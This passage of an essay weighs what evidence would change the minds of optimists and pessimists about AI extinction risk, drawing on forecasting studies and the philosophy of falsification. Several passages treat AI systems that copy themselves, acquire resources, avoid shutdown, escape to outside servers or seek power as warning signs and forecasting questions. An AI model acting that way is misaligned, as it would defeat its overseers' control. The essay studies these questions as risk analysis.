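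Someone can truthfully say that there is no hard evidence yet without saying what would make them reconsider. Barnett and colleagues at least say that they don't require an unfriendly superintelligence. Many sceptics have never needed to be that specific. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics mostly make their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and that few scholarly papers set it out rigorously. They quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Mitchell doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Nobody can test either her belief or Yudkowsky's opposite one today.

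They also reconstruct an argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Someone could accept this argument and still give extinction a high probability, so evidence about the probability doesn't answer it. A pessimist who keeps offering such evidence may conclude that the other person is impossible to satisfy, when the two are talking about different things.

Yudkowsky's essay suggests another reason people might keep waiting. In a 1968 experiment, researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in the second group are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. If he is right,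 some people who ask for harder evidence about AI really want evidence that everyone else will accept. However, this doesn't show that the evidence they already have is strong.

### Who owes the evidence

Many optimists think they don't have to name a standard, because whoever makes an extraordinary claim owes the evidence for it, and few claims are more extraordinary than human extinction. Bengio, by contrast, thinks the basic case for danger is compelling enough, and the stakes high enough, that people should have very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about. In his view, the arguments he hears for not worrying often fall far short of that, and many are only intuitions.

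People in this dispute confuse what to believe with what to allow. Drug regulators make companies test new medicines before selling them because a mistake could do great harm, not because they assume that untested medicines are probably lethal. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing an AI system would do one unit of good and a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in 10,000. A regulator who put the chance at one in 1,000 should refuse, despite being 99.9% sure that there would be no catastrophe.

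If developers haven't shown that a system is safe, that may be a good reason to stop its release, but it is only a weak reason to expect a catastrophe. If pessimists haven't shown that the system is dangerous, an optimist may reasonably keep believing that a catastrophe is unlikely, but can't conclude from this that the system should be released.

Some leading optimists already accept this. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo and two other creators of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly transforms the world. They all agree that developers should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree to this without thinking that a catastrophe is likely.

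A demand for proof of safety can also be impossible for any evidence to meet. Bengio wants strong scientific assurances that a superintelligence wouldn't turn against humanity. If nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, a developer may fairly ask Bengio which results would be enough. Precautions can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. People who propose such measures should therefore provide some evidence too.

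The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor classing some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority. The objection has some force unless Narayanan and Kapoor also say what would move a risk out of that category.

### What would count against "normal technology"

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that it will take decades to transform the economy and society and that people can keep control of it. They call "AI is normal technology" a description, a prediction and a prescription. Facts can refute the first two but not the third, which is advice. They give no probabilities, but say they tried to make predictions that would show whether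 AI is behaving like a normal technology.

AI could bring financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a dangerous early period before regulation, and arms races between attackers and defenders, and still count as a "normal" technology. The journalist Derek Thompson lists all of these as normal for a new technology.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call their thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim. They say its core is that AI's benefits and harms arise when people put it to use, which gives institutions many chances to shape them. They add that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of the thesis.

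Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same rule to news that seems to favour them, although the rule can sound like a refusal to be tested. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, many readers became more sympathetic to their view, and they told these readers that they may not have understood it. If AI's effects will be slow however capable it becomes, then news about capability has a likelihood ratio near one, whether it shows fast or slow progress. The speed of adoption should test the view instead. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But the two camps disagree even about how fast adoption is going, and each seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out.

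They do accept some observations as counting against them:

| If this happens | What they have said | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" by late 2035 | Their view will have failed or stopped being useful | Whether people could agree that it had happened |
| AI systems automate AI research | Their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong | How much automation counts, and how much likelier |
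| AI meaningfully outperforms trained people at forecasting events such as elections | They predict that it won't | How large a lead is meaningful |
| AI meaningfully outperforms trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | They predict that it won't | How large a lead is meaningful |

The first condition is the clearest. In the joint essay, strong AGI means systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. But Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people won't necessarily know, even afterwards, whether someone has built AGI. To make the condition harder to escape, they would have to say who decides whether it has been met.

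They have been less consistent about recursive self-improvement, the automation of AI research so that each generation of AI helps to build a better one. In the *Guide*, they say that it isn't a crux for them, since obstacles in the outside world would remain however well AI redesigned itself, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues listed measuring progress towards it as the first research direction of their new organisation. The *Guide* had already said in the footnote that it mattered, so this looks more like a fuller acceptance of an old condition than a new excuse.

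They have also begun to test it. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them because of poor data, and both left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

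The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two is a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's known position in the debate. They recruited collaborators who don't all share that position, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. The test was part of a larger project, CRUX, whose members have a range of expectations about the future of AI, according to *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*.

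But success in this test might not change their minds much. They write that even if agents overcome these weaknesses, there may be further bottlenecks, including some that nobody has recognised yet. This reasoning is sound, because if AI did 80% of research work a hundred times as fast and people did the rest at their usual speed, the research as a whole would go less than five times as fast. Still, if sceptics can always appeal to an unknown bottleneck, no test result would require them to concede.

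Evidence on the same question is starting to come from AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and that it redacted the evidence METR found most useful. These are fair reasons to give the estimate less weight, but not to ignore it. The estimate also does not settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor's condition has been met, because they never said how much acceleration would count.

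Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" people at forecasting may be the first of their predictions to fail. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Equalling them wouldn't refute the prediction, which was particularly about teams of people with simple automated tools. But AI would need to improve only a little more to refute it, and Narayanan and Kapoor would find a clear and lasting lead over such teams hard to explain away. They based the prediction on a general claim that there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess.

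The joint essay also predicted that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. Both camps may have been wrong about this, because AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, though that might not count if mathematics isn't science or if the AI had too much human help.

### How the two charges compare

An optimist who argues that bottlenecks nobody has recognised will hold AI back is in much the same position as a pessimist who says only that AI will become deadly at some future level of capability. Either may be right, but both should become less confident as AI passes more of the points where they might have expected the bottleneck or the catastrophe.

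Both sides also find it hard to name an early test. The joint essay came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Its writers all expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, so an uneventful 2027 would be little evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view over Kokotajlo's.

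Critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting evidence to fit their theory, while pessimists accuse optimists of changing theories to keep the same conclusion. To prove the first charge, a critic has to establish what the theory originally implied, which was difficult in the dispute over GPT-4 and human values. The second charge is easier to prove against one person, because a reader can compare two dated statements, but much harder to prove against "optimists" as a group, who never shared a theory.

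Sceptics have made more predictions that plainly failed, partly because their predictions were riskier. LeCun claimed that no system trained on text would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, and later systems did learn this. A prediction that AI will one day be able to do something can't be disproved in that way, so the record of people who made such predictions looks better than the risks they took justify.

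## What each side has said would move it

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in this dispute to say what would change their minds and to give probabilities. In one, sceptics and people concerned about AI risk worked together to find questions whose answers would change their views. In the other, researchers interviewed experts about warning signs of extinction, then measured how informative each sign would be to a group of sceptics. Nearly all the answers date from 2022 and 2023, so some respondents may think differently now.

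### Eight weeks of argument

The 20% and 0.12% estimates come from the study Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. The study recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in a 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for questions that might change their minds.

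Hardly anyone was moved by the other side's arguments. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the way governments and the public had responded to GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that side would have put them, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result.

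In other fields, too, opponents who work together seldom convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What a question is worth

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions and about ten minutes on each of the rest. For each question, they gave the chance of a "yes" and their credence in catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated what each person's credence would have to be if the answer was no.

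The report ranks the questions by value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to change a credence, weighted by how likely each answer is. Two illustrations show roughly what a typical member of each group could learn from their own best question.

| | Credence in catastrophe now | Chance of the event | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
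| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The event is good news for the concerned participant and bad news for the sceptic. The simplest way to value these questions is by expected movement in percentage points. The concerned participant has a 20% chance of moving 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving 4.7, so their expected movement is 7.5 points. The sceptic's is only about 0.9.

That comparison is unfair to the sceptic, who can't fall by more than one point. Rosenberg and colleagues thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%, so they used logarithms. If p is someone's credence now and q is their credence after an answer, the information in that answer is:

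q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

For the concerned participant, this comes to 0.123 if the event happens and 0.006 if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the question is worth 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.562 to the same person, so the question is worth about 5% of that. For the sceptic, the question is worth 0.0053 and certainty 0.056, or about 9.5%, so the sceptic's question is better relative to how much each has left to learn.

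The measure accounts for how likely an event is, so a question about an event that would greatly alarm someone can still score low if they think the event is unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but gave this only about a 0.2% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call alarming events like this red flags and reassuring ones green flags. The concerned group's strongest green flag was a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. It would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, and they gave it a 5% chance.

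### The best shared question

The researchers also estimated how much closer each answer would bring two people who disagreed, using all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. One question was the best for 49 of the pairs, and the runner-up was best for only seven. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". (Models have since copied themselves in laboratory tests like Xudong Pan's.)

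The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to about 23% if 2030 ended without it. If it did happen, the concerned group's median risk estimate would stay at 25%, because its members disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer than they had expected, while others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to notice.

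One pair of participants shows how the question would narrow the gap on average. A sceptic whom the report calls Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. After a positive finding, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, so the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. Without one, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both thought a positive finding was the less likely result. On average, they could expect the gap to shrink by a little over one point, or about 5%.

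So even the best shared question would only narrow the gap between the two sides, mainly by reassuring concerned people if evaluators did not find these abilities. If evaluators did find them, the sceptics could raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, as they said they would, and still be more than twenty points away from the concerned group.

### What each side would look for

Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI was doing harm or acquiring the means to do it. Many of them doubted that anything could kill everyone quickly, so they would learn a lot if a panel of top superforecasters concluded that a technology capable of causing extinction was more than 90% likely to exist by 2100. Many also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default. They would take notice if developers had to disable an expensive system because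 it sought power, or if an AI deliberately swung a democratic election.

In both groups, the best question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, would say that their estimates had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates. One explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics' own question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would go to 1%.

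A trusted colleague's change of mind could be a sensible condition for changing one's own, because it may be a sign of new evidence, and Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably meant it that way. But then the condition is a substitute for evidence that the participant can't yet name. It also works only if someone changes their mind for another reason, because no superforecaster will become worried if they all wait for the median superforecaster to do so first.

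Some familiar topics mattered little. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, if AI wrote published review articles and popular apps, or if the government required AI systems to be tested before release. The wording of the questions may sometimes explain this. For example, both groups cared whether AI systems would tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, but four published demonstrations of this would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

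The concerned group learned most from the question of whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, a much later deadline. Its members disagreed about whether that would be good or bad news. One participant, Xander, whose starting estimate was 35%, thought such growth would mean that AI as capable as people, and almost certainly superintelligence, had arrived. Xander would go down to about 25% if humanity survived a year of it, and up to 45% if METR found the three abilities.

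### Interviews about warning signs

The questions in the first study came out of an argument between two camps. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to get better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially. Most interviews followed one path of increasingly serious warnings. An expert might name an event that could happen by 2030, then a worse one by 2050, and give a new probability of extinction at each step.

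The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. For example, one expert had worried about AI locking people out of control of their own lives. This became the question of whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have frozen the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, stopped at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or imposed one of several similar restrictions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a shorter list for more careful forecasts and compared it with popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

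Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the popular questions provided very little information, since people who post questions on forecasting sites are mostly not looking for signs of extinction. The average 2030 question from the interviews was still only about 1.2% as informative as an oracle would be.

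The question about AI restricting people's lives had the highest average value of any that would resolve by 2030, largely because of one forecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their present estimate therefore comes from the possibility of this event, so the estimate should fall to about 0.05% if 2030 passes without it. The other forecasters thought the event much more likely and would mostly learn little from it.

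The superforecasters' most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, and found those resolving between 2040 and 2070 far more informative than those resolving by 2030. They were most interested in whether the world would still have no safe AI of roughly human ability by 2070.

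The study was small, and the eight superforecasters had all taken part in the eight-week project as sceptics, so their preference for evidence of actual harm in both studies does not independently confirm that sceptics in general share it. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how accurate such conditional forecasts are. The forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent ones. Some of their answers implied that extinction preceded by a particular warning was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible.

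### Why 2030 may settle little

A hypothetical dispute from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain the 5% figure. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives this growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so by 2031 they would agree almost completely.

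Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants disagreed less about what would happen by 2030, though sometimes widely, than about what it would mean for the rest of the century. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. A sceptic who expects the danger to come mostly after 2100 won't learn much about it if nothing alarming happens by 2030.

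The choice of outcome may also exaggerate the disagreement. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he considers extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with this view could lose all hope of people staying in control and hardly change their estimate of the chance of extinction.

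The study leaves open the possibility that events before 2030 could move people. The 5% is an average for one question and one typical pair, and the researchers did not ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together. McCaslin and colleagues did ask seven sceptical superforecasters about combinations of four warnings, two of which could come by 2030 and two by 2050. If all four came, the group's average estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the 17% that the concerned experts already gave. If none came, the group's estimate would fall to about 0.3%.

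The 0.94% was a surprise, since the average had been 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. Two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold. Events may have worried them, or they may have noticed that their old estimates didn't fit what they would believe in particular circumstances, as Carlsmith did with his own.

By 2030, people may also have learned which group forecasts better. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so that record doesn't yet give anyone a reason to defer to either group. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute hopes that the 2030 questions will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have distinctive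 views on existential risk. Even then, accuracy on those questions would be limited evidence that someone's forecasts for 2100 are right.

### Conditions stated in public

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It put the chance of existential catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070, and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and offered the same amount for moving that to 10% or 45%. The prize for moving either estimate below 3% or above 75% was $1.5 million.

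With these thresholds, the Fund specified how far its credences would have to move but not what would move them. An author could win with an argument alone, and nobody outside the Fund could have checked whether it had been persuaded. It never had to decide, because FTX collapsed that November, before the Fund had awarded the prizes.

Open Philanthropy, which funded both studies described above, took over the idea in 2023 and ran its own contest to test its arguments about AI and find new considerations. It had chosen the winners by that September. But an essay can win a contest by being better than the others, so choosing winners doesn't commit a funder to having changed its mind by any particular amount.

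The best-known public condition on the pessimists' side concerns policy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is an action trigger, so a signatory could come to think superintelligence safe and still want the ban to continue because the public opposed building it. The statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, so two signatories could disagree about whether it had been reached.

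Yudkowsky and Soares became slightly more optimistic because of the experiment with faulty code. This was a real change of view, but they reported it after the result, so it doesn't count as stating in advance what would change their minds.

Some people say their view depends little on the evidence others watch most closely. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises a conversation with an anonymous computer scientist on the alignment team of a major AI company. This researcher puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25% and the chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity at 85%. The researcher agreed with the interviewer's remark that details of what AI systems can do now didn't sound very important to this view.

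The researcher argues that our descendants would eventually become alien to us even without AI, and that AI will make this happen faster. They think the only stable outcomes are runaway competition that leaves no room for people and a permanent tyranny with fixed values. A new model's test scores would hardly affect that argument, just as Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden breakthrough would hardly affect theirs. The researcher admits that the evidence is weaker and more speculative than governments usually want before adopting expensive policies. They are convinced partly because accomplished people agree with them and the objections they hear are so poor. This suggests that a good objection might move them, but they don't say what it would have to show.

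The table sorts the main conditions by how much of the norm they satisfy and by whether they could be met in time.

| Condition | Stated response | Form | Could it be met before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Median sceptic goes from 0.1% to 1% | Strong, except that it is anonymous and not binding | Yes |
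| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates by 2030 | Median concerned participant goes from 25% to 6% | Strong, except that it is anonymous and not binding | Yes |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds badly | Sceptical superforecasters become 23 times as worried, on average | Strong, except that it is anonymous and not binding | Yes, but only after a disaster |
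| Humanity survives a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 | Xander goes from 35% to about 25% | Strong, except that it is anonymous and not binding | Only once the feared AI exists |
| Someone develops and deploys strong AGI by late 2035 | Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed or stopped being useful | Middle | Only if the AGI doesn't cause one |
| Someone produces a persuasive enough analysis | The Future Fund goes from 15% to 7% or 35% | Numbers without an observation | Yes |
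| Scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe, and the public supports it | People who signed the statement accept an end to the ban | Action trigger with no numbers or date | Yes |

The people who gave the most precise conditions used aliases, so nobody outside the project can hold them to what they said. Narayanan and Kapoor gave theirs under their own names, but their condition depends on strong AGI arriving. If it is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it might kill everyone before anyone could learn from it.

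## Telling an honest revision from an evasion

Suppose evaluators announce in 2029 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A sceptic had said that this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they stay at 0.1%. They may be stubborn or dishonest, or they may have discovered a good reason to think the finding means less than they expected. Other people need some way to tell which.

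### Uranus and Mercury

A theory rarely implies anything observable by itself. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs Newton's law of gravitation, but also further beliefs, called auxiliary assumptions, about the masses of nearby bodies and whether the telescope works. If the planet appears somewhere else, the astronomer can conclude only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to beliefs about the world in general. Quine wrote that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

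By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law and dropped the assumption that astronomers already knew every large planet. They worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

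Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's law predicted. The point of the orbit closest to the sun was moving round too fast, by about an eightieth of a degree per century. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, lay between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan, and a few reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. This time Newton's law was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

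Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, and it would have been unfair to call him evasive in 1859. A test that the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 explains why. He thought scientists may protect a theory's central claims by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around them, provided the adjusted theory predicts something new. Ideally, some of the new predictions also come true. Le Verrier's hypotheses each predicted a planet that astronomers could look for, though only Neptune existed. If Vulcan's supporters had decided after years of searching that it was too dark for any telescope to see, they would have been protecting Newton's law without predicting anything new.

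Lakatos set no time limit on sticking with a theory that is doing badly, because it can recover. He thought people could rationally stick with one as long as they didn't deceive themselves about the risk. *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) objects that Lakatos, Popper and others gave too little thought to what scientists lose by ignoring results that refute a theory, and doubts that lessons from the hard sciences necessarily apply to psychology. They may apply even less well to AI risk, because no theory of AI's drives is precise enough for a calculation like Le Verrier's, which showed where to point a telescope.

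### How much of the blame a theory should take

People can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to lower their credence in a theory after a failed prediction, which they can't do with Lakatos's test. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that training gives AI agents goals their developers didn't intend, and 60% sure that today's agents are capable enough to act on such goals in a particular test. Suppose also that the agents are certain to misbehave if both beliefs are true, and have an even chance of misbehaving otherwise.

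The agents behave perfectly. If the two beliefs are independent, the pessimist should now be only 13% sure that the agents were capable enough, and 78% sure of the theory about training. Confidence in the auxiliary assumption about capability should fall further because the pessimist was less sure of it to begin with, but confidence in the theory should still fall by 12 points.

Suppose someone then examines the agents separately and shows that they were too weak to act on any such goals. The pessimist can go back to 90%, because the test could not have revealed anything about the theory. So people may keep their old credence if they can show that an auxiliary assumption was false, but should lower it a little if they only suggest that it might have been.

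### The invisible gardener

Antony Flew thought that believers could revise a claim so often that nothing was left of it. Flew, Hare and Mitchell debate this in *Theology & Falsification* (1971), a symposium first published in 1950. Flew tells a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing with many flowers and many weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch but see nobody. The believer suggests that the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nothing touches the fence, and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener can't be seen, smelled, touched or shocked. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

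Flew calls this "death by a thousand qualifications". No single change looks like giving up the claim, so people can abandon all of it without noticing. His serious example is the claim that God loves people as a father loves his children. When a child dies of cancer, believers may explain that God's love is not like human love. Flew asks what would have to happen for them to admit that God does not love us.

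Basil Mitchell replies with a story about a wartime resistance fighter who spends a night talking to a stranger. The Stranger says he secretly commands the resistance and asks the fighter to trust him whatever happens. The fighter is completely convinced. Later he sometimes sees the Stranger helping the resistance and sometimes in police uniform, handing its members over to the enemy. The fighter goes on believing the Stranger is on his side.

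Mitchell thinks this can be reasonable, as long as the fighter feels "the full force of the conflict". The fighter admits that the arrests count against his belief, but he doesn't treat them as decisive, because that first night gave him a reason for trust. He would be unreasonable if he dismissed the arrests, or if he said that being "on our side" includes behaviour like that.

Mitchell doesn't think anyone can say in advance how long the fighter may hold out before his belief becomes silly. If Mitchell is right, it may be unfair to ask people to name in advance what would change their minds. But someone who can put even rough numbers on the evidence can say what would change theirs. Suppose the fighter starts out 99% sure the Stranger is on his side, and thinks each arrest is three times as likely if the Stranger is a traitor. If he sees only arrests, he should be 92% sure after two, 55%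 sure after four and 29% sure after five. Mitchell could fairly reply that the fighter has no such numbers. The fighter has also promised to be loyal, which nobody owes to a theory about AI.

### Four questions about an excuse

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when people don't move as they said they would:

1. Did they mention the exception before the event? If so, they are only applying their own rule.
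2. Does the excuse rule out anything new? Neptune had to be in a particular part of the sky, but Flew's gardener could be anywhere.
3. Do they apply the same reasoning to evidence they like? R. M. Hare, the second speaker in the symposium, imagines a lunatic who thinks all Oxford dons want to murder him. When a don is kind to him, he puts it down to cunning. He would hardly excuse a rude don as secretly friendly.
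4. Do they admit that the excuse costs them some confidence? Mitchell's fighter does. Unless someone has separately confirmed the excuse, it should cost them something.

A revision can do badly on one of the four questions and still be honest. Before Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers had not said that an unseen planet might disturb it, but Neptune was still a good explanation. An excuse that does badly on all four questions is an evasion, even if the person offering it is sincere.

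An imaginary pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and promises to raise it to 72% if an AI agent copies itself to outside servers by the deadline, or lower it to 33% if none does. The deadline passes without a case. The pessimist writes, "AI companies tightened their security in 2027, so the agents never had a chance. I'm staying at 50%."

The original condition didn't mention security. But the excuse does rule something out, because if agents have been trying to escape and failing, the companies should have records of blocked attempts, and agents on badly protected machines should sometimes have succeeded. A pessimist who says so and names the records to check is doing what Le Verrier did. The third question is more awkward, because if the pessimist used to cite poor security as a reason to worry, better security should now reassure them. Some figure between 33% and 50% might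 be fair, but 50% gives no weight to either the quiet years or the better security.

The optimist at 2% has promised to go to 5% after a copying incident, and this time one happens. The agent ran on a model whose files anyone could download, and hobbyists had removed its safety training. The optimist writes, "This has nothing to do with the models that companies sell. I'm staying at 2%."

The optimist's condition covered any AI agent, so this exception is new too. Whether it is honest depends mostly on what the optimist now says about incidents with unaltered models. The promised 5% was an average over incidents with altered and unaltered models. If the optimist had thought the two equally likely, and an altered model leaves them at 2%, then an unaltered one must take them to 8%. An optimist who publishes the 8% has revised their view in a way that could embarrass them later, while one who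 doesn't has only kept the old number and added an excuse. Readers could also check whether the optimist ever cited the good behaviour of altered models as reassuring.

### What experts did when their forecasts failed

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of how experts respond when they turn out to be wrong. He became interested in the subject in the 1980s, when he watched American political advisers fail to foresee the rise of the Soviet reformer Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the summary of Tetlock's talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), advisers on the left and the right both rationalised their mistakes, and neither side seemed able to learn from what happened.

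Over nearly 20 years, Tetlock asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. The experts rated how likely each outcome was, and they did barely better than someone who gave each a one-in-three chance. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in an interview that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

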